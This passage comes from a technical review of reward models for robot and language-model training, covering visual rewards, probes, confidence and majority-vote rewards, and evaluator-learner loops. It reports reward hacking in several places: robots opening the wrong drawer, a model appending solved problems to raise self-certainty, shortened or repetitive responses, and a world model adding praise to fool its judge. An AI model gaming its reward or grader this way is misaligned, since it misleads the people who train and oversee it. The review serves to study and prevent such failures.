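The fault also appeared on a real robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a robot arm with a matching cabinet, 120 times for each kind of reward. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of attempts before the training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the ground truth. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground truth. The gap in wrong-object failures between the two rewards is 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25, so the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

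### Why the accuracy figures looked good

Developers usually check how well a reward model separates successes from failures and whether the policy's success rate goes up. Robometer passed both checks here.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC was .850. For successes against wrong-object failures alone it was .539, little better than guessing. The overall figure hides this because it is an average, weighted by how common each kind of failure is. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were others, most of which made little progress. Robometer separated successes from those others with an AUROC of .914:

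(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

A model that guessed at random between the right and the wrong drawer would still score .84 overall. The correlation Lee and colleagues found between accuracy and results may well hold on average, but average accuracy over all failures is weak evidence of accuracy on a rare kind that the policy can learn to produce. In theory, too, a small average error in a learned reward does not guarantee a good policy.

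Luo and colleagues then changed only the instruction and had Robometer score the same videos again. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer wrongly scored higher on average (.747) than attempts that had opened the top one (.602). So Robometer's score depends on the type of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward's model made the same mistake by a smaller margin. Both training sets included swapped instructions, but the models evidently did not learn this distinction from them. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of the right action on the wrong object.

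### Why success and failure grow together

It may seem odd that training increased an outcome that Robometer scored slightly below success. Luo and colleagues explain it with an idealised form of training, in which the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from its old behaviour:

E[r] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here π₀ is the old policy, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over attempts τ by the new policy, of ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)). At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one attempt to another cannot bring any gain, so r(τ) − β ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) must have the same value for every attempt. Solving for π gives

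π(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best new policy is the old one with every attempt reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

To see the effect, take the real starting rates and some invented rewards, with β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Old rate | Reward | exp(r/β) | Old rate × exp(r/β) | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 31% |
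| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.839 | 46% |

The success rate and the wrong-object rate both rise, while other failures become less common. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.25 here, regardless of whether it scores above or below success. Robometer's real averages on the starting policy were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so the formula predicts that successes and wrong-object failures will both become more common.

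Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 real attempts in this way and predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Eight training runs produced rises of 10.0 and 10.2 points. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size because it can only reweight behaviour that the old policy already showed, whereas training also creates new behaviour.

The weaker the penalty, the more it matters which outcome has the highest reward. Suppose the two rewards are swapped, so that success gets 0.55 and the wrong object gets 0.6. With β = 0.5, the success rate still rises, to 28%. With β = 0.02, it falls to 9%, and the wrong object accounts for the remaining 91%. A falling success rate would expose this familiar form of reward hacking.

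Luo and colleagues observed this too, in a restricted set-up where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy. In two runs with Robometer, successes on the drawer task dropped from 22 of 128 attempts to 8, while wrong-object failures rose from 22 to 107. LIV failed similarly on another task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and leave a blue one alone. Over four runs, training on LIV's similarity score cut successes from 81 of 256 attempts to 16. Training on the ground truth raised them to 226, and LIV's average score fell as the robot improved. On the drawer task, however, none of six runs with LIV clearly increased wrong-object failures. The fault depends on the combination of reward model, task and starting policy.

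### A check before training

Because the formula needs only the old policy's attempts, it can give a warning in advance. Luo and colleagues' check has four steps:

1. Run the untrained policy a few hundred times.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the attempts they compete with.

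On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so it is compared with the average of all attempts. A stacking task needed a different comparison. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by position rather than colour, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target.

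Robometer gave higher scores when the cube came from the second position, regardless of which cube it was. With the decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged .67 and target stacks .55, so the check predicted trouble. Training on Robometer's scores then raised decoy stacks from 20% of attempts to 69%, whereas training on the ground truth eliminated them. With the cubes swapped, the check predicted no trouble, and training on Robometer's scores reduced decoy stacks from 18% to zero. In a third arrangement, training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. The check again predicted no trouble, and decoy stacks again fell to zero.

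The check was right in all nine studies by Luo and colleagues, who made seven of the predictions before training. It takes 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a real robot, a person could label that many videos by hand. But someone has to think of the failure before they can label it, and the untrained policy has to produce it at least occasionally. The nine studies also covered only two tasks.

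### Putting the other objects back

When a reward fails the check, making smaller changes to the policy doesn't help, because wrong-object failures grew steadily as training moved the policy further from the old one. Subtracting the score for an instruction that names the wrong drawer made the ranking worse, but removing the evidence that caused Robometer's errors worked.

After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues copied the simulator's state, moved every object the instruction does not name back to where it started, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot pulled the upper drawer instead of the one named, the new images show the upper drawer in its original position, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. The average score of wrong-object failures dropped from .61 to .19, below the new overall average of .27.

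Training on this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained on this reward made wrong-object failures in 10.8% of attempts, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

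Two controls help explain the result. The first rendered the images a second time without moving anything back, and this did not stop the wrong-object failures. The second gave no reward whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm. The robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so this rule withheld the reward from nearly all of them, and successes fell from 88 of 512 to 25.

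The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can move objects back. It would also be awkward for a task in which the robot has to move something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box blocking the drawer. Another remedy is an external check, for which Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on simulator labels of success and failure. When they used this classifier as the reward to train a second starting policy, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase.

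### Rewards that are too easy to earn, and too hard

The policies in these experiments could already open the drawer occasionally. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which robots start from random movements, with no demonstrations and no reward except the scores of a vision-language model. The model, also called SOLE-R1, describes in words what has changed since the last step and then outputs a progress score. Robots trained on its scores reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks. When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025, provided the scores instead, robots reached that level on 7 and 5 tasks respectively. With Robometer and RoboReward, they had almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks.

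Schroeder and colleagues compared the success each model perceived with the robot's true success. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has hacked the reward. If both are low, the reward was too flat or too noisy to learn from. Failures with GPT-5 and Gemini were mostly reward hacking. For example, the models counted an object hidden behind the gripper as lifted. Failures with SOLE-R1 were mostly of the second kind. It often missed brief events, such as a latch releasing, and gave low scores when the images didn't show whether the robot held an object. Scoring unclear cases low makes the reward difficult to hack, but it can also leave unrewarded the near misses that a policy needs to build on early in training.

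Changes to SOLE-R1's training shifted its failures between weak signals and reward hacking. Without the written reasoning, its scores became flatter and more of its failures came from a weak signal. Without videos of genuine failures, reward hacking increased, even though the training still included successful videos played partly in reverse. These reversed videos show a robot undoing its work, but they cannot show a gripper hovering beside a handle that it never pulls.

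Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of a reward that is too easy to earn in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*. They asked a frozen vision-language model whether a simulated robot had fitted a nut onto a peg. The model often answered yes while the robot was still picking up the nut. During training, the predicted reward climbed while true success stayed at zero. The reweighting formula may explain part of this. If the old policy almost never succeeds, true successes remain rare even after the exponential factor multiplies their probability, and the false successes take over.

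Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes the question and leaves the model alone. A second vision-language model looks at a few demonstrations and at the first one's mistakes, and rewrites the instruction. The system keeps a new wording only if it improves

(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips scored 1)

Because the weight is small, avoiding false successes matters far more than catching every real one. On a task of moving a can, the new wording cut false successes on the demonstration clips from 26.1% to zero, but the share of real successes the model recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Some wordings worked even though they were false, such as one that called a blue stick red, apparently because they matched what the model detected in the images.

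Policies trained with the new instructions did better on most tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the result was about as good as with a hand-written success test. But the search can only correct mistakes that appear in the clips, which are the opening parts of successful demonstrations. They show unfinished attempts but never show a robot finishing the job on the wrong object.

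### When these rewards have worked

Visual rewards have improved robot policies. Liang and colleagues trained real robots in several ways and found success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in each case. Lee and colleagues' larger model led to better real-robot policies than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, and came closer to the results of human scoring. The fault that Luo and colleagues found can still occur when success rates rise, as they did in Luo's experiments.

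The safest use is probably as a supplement to a real task reward. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, kept the reward for completing the task and added a bonus for the change in predicted progress p, a form of potential-based shaping:

r = r_task + γp(next) − p(now)

The progress model was trained partly on comparisons between moments in a single attempt. If a cup slips from the gripper, nobody can say exactly how much progress remains, but it is clearly less than before the slip. The progress model and Robometer were both adapted with ten recordings of each task, then frozen before the policies were trained. The table shows average success on real robots after 30 minutes of training.

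| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Task reward and Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Task reward and Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

A version of the model trained further on only the comparisons ordered more moments correctly than the full model, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, so the policy had almost no bonus to learn from. Labels based on elapsed time gave the scores a usable range.

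A poor bonus can also lower success when it is added to a real task reward. In one group of ten simulated tasks, policies with the task reward alone reached 66% success, while policies that also received Robometer's bonus reached 56%.

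## Can a language model's internal signals reward its own training?

A language model produces numbers that can serve as rewards in its own training, whereas a visual reward model scores the learner's behaviour from outside. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the language model's layers compute activations, which are numbers that encode the text so far. The model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations, such as whether a claim is false. They can also measure the model's confidence from its probabilities or from the answers it gives most often.

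### Probes that grade corrections

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model states as fact. The research came from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks. The team trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on questions that called for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

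Before the training, a stronger model with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false. It also graded attempts to repair the false ones. The probes learned to reproduce these labels from the activations of the original Gemma. The system then worked as follows:

1. A localisation probe marks each stretch of text that contains a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
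3. If the estimate is high, the policy receives the doubtful claim in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a suitable reply.
4. One of two further probes grades the reply, depending on whether it is a retraction or a correction.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy with this grade.

In step 4, the probe reads the activations of the unchanged base model as it processes the policy's reply, not the policy's own activations. The evaluator is therefore frozen, and the policy can affect its reward only through the text it writes. The base model also scores the reply on whether it is legible and on whether it is on topic, and the final reward is the product of these two scores and the probe's score. Training against a probe can produce outputs that score well but lack the property the probe is meant to measure, and Prasad and colleagues leave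 open whether longer training would do so here.

With the probes running and the best of 32 replies chosen for each doubtful claim, hallucinations fell by 58%. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the policy making fewer false claims in the first place and 13 from the repairs themselves. The other 35 came from inserting the repairs into the answer while the policy was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.

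Training accounts for only part of this reduction. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same probes and its repairs inserted in the same way. The probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's false claims. The policy corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The main advantage of the probes is their lower cost. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064, about 90 times as much. Using the probes to pick the best of 256 replies also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's own ratings of its replies from 1 to 10.

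Prasad and colleagues ran several tests for over-optimisation. A policy could reduce its false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained policy averaged 63.4 claims per answer, close to the original model's 63.6. With repairs inserted, the average fell to 59.1. The grading probes picked equally good replies whether they used the trained policy's activations or the base model's, so training had not made the probes less effective. Scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini picked the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

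Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results. If it consistently mistakes some kind of false claim for a true one, the probes will have learned the same mistake and the evaluation will not show it. The researchers checked many of the labels by hand, which reduces this worry.

Probe scores can also adjust a reward that already exists. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract a concept's score s from the reward r:

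r′ = r − λs

With λ = 0.5, a response with a reward of 2 and an overconfidence score of 1 gets a final reward of 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the policy gains less from sounding overconfident. In a test, 5% of a model's training data was rewritten to display a trait such as overconfidence or cheerfulness. The model picked up the trait, and subtracting the trait's score from the reward removed much of it.

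### A judge whose probabilities stay accurate

A probe's score is calibrated if, among replies that score 0.8, about 80% are good. Prasad and colleagues checked this on a fixed set of examples, but a policy's replies change as it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) measured calibration on the policy's own replies throughout training.

Their judge is a 26-billion-parameter language model with an added readout, which turns the model's last hidden state into a probability p that an answer is correct. They ask the question twice, with the options "correct" and "incorrect" in either order, and average the results. Then they adjust the average:

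r = σ(a · ln(p/(1 − p)) + b)

Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze the whole judge. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a raw probability of 0.80 becomes a reward of 0.71.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained on mathematics problems for 100 steps. The table gives its accuracy afterwards on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

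| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random numbers | 72.8% |
| Judge without the added readout | 75.5% |
| Calibrated readout | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward is an important control because other researchers have seen Qwen models improve at mathematics even when the rewards were random. Here the models hardly improved with random rewards, so the gain came from the judge.

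For the judge without the readout, Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated a model of the same size in the same way but took its verdict from its next-token probabilities. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, its probabilities missed the true accuracy by 0.141 on average, compared with 0.074 for the readout. The readout's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run. If the policy had been learning to fool the readout, the reward should have risen above the accuracy.

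Better calibration did not clearly produce a better policy, since the 1.3-point difference between the two judges is within the noise. One reason is that in 57% of cases the policy's eight answers to a problem were all right or all wrong, which left the judges little to distinguish.

The calibration also failed on hard problems. When the policy trained only on problems it usually got wrong, the judge gave its answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. Accuracy on MATH500 then rose to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each training condition only once, tested the reward only on mathematics, and used a judge built by their own company. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, so some of the gain may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

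### Confidence and majority votes

The probes and the judge needed labelled examples before they could give a reward. A reward based on the policy's own confidence needs none. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which rewards a response for its self-certainty:

C = (1/n) Σₜ KL(U‖pₜ), where KL(U‖p) = −(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V · pⱼ)

The response has n tokens, and the vocabulary has V. The model's probabilities at step t are pₜ, and U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token a probability of 1/V. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a self-certainty of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51, and 0.99 and 0.01 give 1.61. The score is the same whether the likelier token is right or wrong.

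Intuitor uses GRPO, a standard algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The scores usually come from an answer key, but Intuitor uses the model's self-certainty instead.

Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), another method from 2025, uses a majority vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, write its rule as

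r = 1 if the response's answer is the most common one among N samples, and 0 otherwise.

If eight samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, the five responses that end in 12 each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0.

In both methods, the evaluator shares all its parameters with the learner. Zhao and colleagues still got good results with Qwen2.5-3B after training it only on mathematics problems.

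| Reward during training | School maths (GSM8K) | MATH500 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Zhao and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. Around the 100th update, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score. Responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the policy, and they concluded that such a scorer prevents reward hacking.

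GRPO treats each response's self-certainty as a fixed number and only makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In another test, Zhao and colleagues instead followed the gradient of self-certainty itself, and performance collapsed. Much the same happens in the one-action example, where the reward equals the learner's own parameter.

### Sharpening, worked on one question

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards strengthen the preferences the model started with. The argument uses the exponential reweighting that also explained the robot and the wrong drawer. With a vote as the reward, every response that ends in the majority answer gets its probability multiplied by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the policy. If the majority answer had a total probability of p, an ideal update raises it to

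p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with a probability of 0.6 and another with 0.4, and let β = 1. The majority's probability after one update is 1.63/(1.63 + 0.4), or 0.80. If the same answer keeps winning the vote, further updates give these values:

| Updates | Average reward | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if the majority is wrong |
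|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 97% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 99% | 1% |

The average reward rises identically in both cases, so nobody could tell from the reward alone whether the model was improving. With an answer key, the model with the wrong majority would have improved from 40% to 64% after one update and 83% after two.

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 1 if every update increases it and the majority answer never changes. The second condition requires many samples. With eight, the answer with a probability of 0.4 wins the vote outright about 17% of the time. In real training, each step moves only part of the way to the ideal update, which slows the process but doesn't change its direction. For confidence rewards, He and colleagues give a more general version of the argument.

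Sharpening can improve a model considerably without teaching it anything new. Suppose every question has two possible answers, the model gives one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the more likely answer is right on 70% of questions. A single response is correct 54% of the time at the start (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) and 70% of the time after full sharpening, when the model always gives the answer that previously took a majority vote to find.

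The theorem also implies that accuracy on the training questions can't end up below the share that the original majority gets right. If accuracy drops to almost zero, something outside the theorem must be the cause. A likely cause is that updates on one question change the answers to others, and so change the majorities.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with the vote as its reward. At first it matched or beat the same model trained with an answer key. Later its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five rewards of this kind, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

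They also used a confidence reward to train the model separately on each of 25 problems. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and only its confidence in that answer increased. The answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had seen the same pattern with three confidence rewards. Most of their models improved for about 20 steps and then declined, some to below their starting accuracy. The early gain came mainly from following instructions better, such as giving the answer in the required format, and less from better reasoning. In an extreme example, Zhao and colleagues' smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, solved 0.2% of the school problems before training, when it mostly produced repetitive nonsense in response to chat prompts, and 71.1% afterwards. Models that already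 followed instructions well gained little in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The later decline may be connected with the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which Zhang and colleagues found became rarer during training. These words often come at points where a chain of reasoning could go several ways, so the model predicts them with low confidence, and a confidence reward discourages them.

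Later runs also contradict the conclusion that letting the scorer change with the policy prevents reward hacking. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, trained two models with Intuitor, and self-certainty rose while accuracy on mathematics fell to zero.

### Short answers, repeated text and lost uncertainty

The exact form of a reward affects how the policy collapses. One reward in He and colleagues' comparison was the product of the token probabilities in a response. The policy learned to write responses that were too short, because this product shrinks as a response gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response scores 0.35 and a 100-token response scores 0.00003.

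Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition instead. Suppose a response has ten tokens with an entropy of 1 bit each. Adding 90 repeated tokens that the model can predict with certainty lowers the average from 1 bit to 0.1 bits, although the reasoning hasn't changed. With self-certainty or the majority vote as the reward, performance declined more slowly and with less obvious symptoms.

These patterns can change even when the reward stays the same. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on self-certainty and saw its responses shrink from about 990 tokens to about 100. The model's entropy fell from 2.4 to 0.08 in 60 steps, which left almost no variation for the policy to learn from. With a reward based on agreement between answers, responses instead became longer and less predictable but kept ending in one dominant answer, and accuracy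 on school mathematics dropped from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied programming, where voting on answers is hard because two correct programs can look completely different. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, and compared these with a reward for passing tests. The table shows the policies after 100 steps.

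| Measure | Near the start | Confidence rewards | Test-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Entropy of the response | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

One reward produced short answers, repetition and low entropy together. The best confidence reward briefly reached 16.6% accuracy at step 30, slightly above the test-based reward's 15.4% at step 100. Accuracy with the self-certainty reward had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

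Jin and colleagues also found that after self-certainty training, the model was more confident in both right and wrong answers, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than after test-based training. Zhao and colleagues had reported the opposite, that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly after training with Intuitor. The two experiments differ in model, task and length of training, so the disagreement may only mean that confidence is informative early in training and becomes less so later.

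### Where these rewards still help

Whether the vote reward leads to collapse depends heavily on the amount of training data. He and colleagues trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Measured by KL divergence, a policy trained on 32 problems changed about half as much as one trained on 512. The researchers suspect that the policy trained on 32 problems memorised the answers and that its general behaviour stayed mostly the same.

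This makes the vote reward suitable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without their solutions. On a set of 40 competition problems, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Training on 32 problems where almost every majority answer was wrong still improved accuracy on other problems. The policy became more certain of its wrong answers, but greater certainty in general seems to have helped on problems where its preferences were right.

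Training worked less well for programming. Jin and colleagues trained their model on the same 279 problems they used to test it, and accuracy still declined, though later. Rewarding self-certainty reduced accuracy from 16% to 10%.

Stability also depends on the starting model. One Qwen model that its developers had already trained on worked solutions stayed stable under the vote reward, while the corresponding base model collapsed by step 200. As a diagnostic, He and colleagues train several candidate models with the vote reward and record the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with an answer key, and the diagnostic used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training. They describe it as needing no correct answers, but measuring the accuracy of the rewards seems to require some.

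Confidence training can also be used briefly before training with tests. When Jin and colleagues switched to tests after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when it trained with tests from the beginning, but switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. The early switch saves some of the work of writing tests but does not improve the result.

### Methods against collapse

Joarder and colleagues combine two rewards that fail in opposite ways, self-certainty and the share of samples that agree with a response's answer. In the example with eight samples, the second reward would be 0.625 for the answer 12, 0.25 for 15 and 0.125 for 9. The two rewards have different scales, so the method subtracts each one's average within the group and divides by its standard deviation before adding them with equal weight.

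This combination delayed the collapse to about step 250 but did not prevent it. Joarder and colleagues therefore added a penalty for changing the 2% of tokens that contribute most to the loss of entropy. Most of these tokens already have a high probability under the model and occur in highly rewarded responses. The table gives each model's final accuracy on school mathematics as a share of its best accuracy during the run.

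| Model (training steps) | Answer key | Self-certainty alone | Combined reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (340) | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (340) | 98% | 0% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (240) | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (200) | 99% | 81% | 98% |

Each figure comes from a single run, and none of the runs reached 1,000 steps, the point after which He and colleagues' most stable setting failed. The results therefore show that training stays stable for much longer, though perhaps not indefinitely.

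Lu and colleagues keep self-certainty as the only signal but make it harder to earn a reward. A response with many confident phrases can have high average certainty even if the model is unsure of a calculation in it. Their method, SIF, sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and compares responses at several levels of this ranking. A response beats another if it is more certain at enough of these levels, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Prompts on which every response earns the same reward don't contribute to the update.

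Over 12 benchmarks, the final SIF policies averaged 26.2%, 39.2% and 45.3% for three starting models, compared with 24.9%, 34.5% and 43.5% for Intuitor. The comparison gave Intuitor an advantage, because Lu and colleagues used its best checkpoint and SIF's last one. On two of the three models, SIF also scored higher than training with an answer key. The third model still declined somewhat, with its last checkpoint scoring 1.3 points below the one that did best in validation.

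He and colleagues asked a model to check its own solutions to the puzzle Countdown and used its verdicts as the reward. Countdown players combine given numbers to reach a target, which is hard, but checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. Around step 200 the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy recovered, and true performance kept rising. He and colleagues class this as an external reward because it depends on a calculation instead of the model's confidence. But the same model still does the checking, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. A short program could check the arithmetic without depending on a prompt's wording.

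## What happens when the evaluator and the learner train together?

The learner's outputs change during training, even when the evaluator is frozen. For example, a reward model for language models learns from a fixed set of responses, but the policy soon writes responses unlike any in that set. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many reward models become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes.

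The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes how a learner can exploit such faults. The learner was a language world model, which predicts how an environment such as a computer terminal will respond to an agent's commands. A judge model graded each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factuality and consistency. The learner began to add praise to its predictions, such as a statement that an operation had succeeded and filled in every field correctly. This raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate.

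The team added a second reward from programs that check some of the predictions and return either right or wrong. The judge's score has nine times the weight of the programs' result. Passing a check is worth 2.5 points on the 25-point scale, so praise would have to raise the judge's score by about 2.8 points to make up for failing one. The team also had the judge require exact matches for content with only one correct form, and it removed everything but the marked prediction before grading.

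The alternative is to retrain the evaluator on the policy's recent outputs. This makes the outputs familiar to the evaluator, but the policy has shaped them, and they still need labels. If the evaluator provides the labels itself, it trains on its own mistakes. In the Qwen case, a judge retrained on its own grades would have seen many examples of praise marked as good work.

### A small model of the loop

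Let e be the evaluator's error, the amount by which it overrates some kind of output, such as long answers. In each round, external checks remove a share c of the error. The learner also produces more of what the evaluator overrates, and retraining on those outputs adds k times the error. The error in the next round is

e′ = (1 − c + k)e

Suppose k is 0.3 and the error starts at 1.

| Share corrected (c) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
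|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The checks don't have to catch everything, but they have to remove more error than the learner adds.

This illustration leaves out a good deal. In practice, c and k change during training. For example, checking gets harder as the outputs get more sophisticated, and a stronger learner finds the evaluator's faults faster. A single number also doesn't show where the errors are. The checks may correct one fault while the learner exploits another, as when a reward model recognises failed attempts in general but misses those that involve the wrong drawer.

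The model also omits any source of new errors. If each round adds a fixed amount b, the error settles at b/(c − k) instead of zero. With b = 0.02 and k = 0.3, it settles at 0.1 when c = 0.5 and at 0.4 when c = 0.35.

### Learning at two speeds

Actor-critic theory deals with the moving target by making the two modules learn at different speeds. Let aₜ be the size of the critic's update at step t and bₜ the size of the actor's. Both shrink over time, slowly enough that their sums are infinite, so learning can go as far as it needs to, but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite, so noise averages out. The two-timescale condition is that

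bₜ/aₜ → 0

The actor thus learns more and more slowly relative to the critic. The policy changes so little between the critic's updates that the critic can nearly converge on the right values for it, and the actor can learn as if the critic had already converged. With aₜ = 1/t^0.6 for the critic and bₜ = 1/t for the actor, for example, the two step sizes are equal at the first update. The actor's is 16% as large as the critic's by update 100, and 1% as large by update 100,000.

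The usual proofs assume a simple critic, such as a weighted sum of fixed features, so they don't cover large neural networks. They also require the critic's error to include the real reward. Without that reward, updating an evaluator faster only makes its estimates settle sooner on values that aren't based on real reward.

### Chasing a classifier

In adversarial imitation learning, the evaluator and the learner train against each other. The evaluator is a classifier that learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from an expert's demonstrations of a task. The learner earns a reward when the classifier classifies its behaviour as the expert's. The demonstrations give the evaluator a fixed reference, but the two modules can still keep adapting to each other without converging.

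Suppose the expert drives at 50 km/h and the learner at 50 + x. The classifier gives the learner a reward of w · x, so when w is positive, driving faster earns more reward. At each update, the learner adds 0.5w to x, and the classifier subtracts 0.5x from w. Both use the values from before the update.

| Update | Learner's speed (km/h) | w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
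| 7 | 71.7 | −2.3 |

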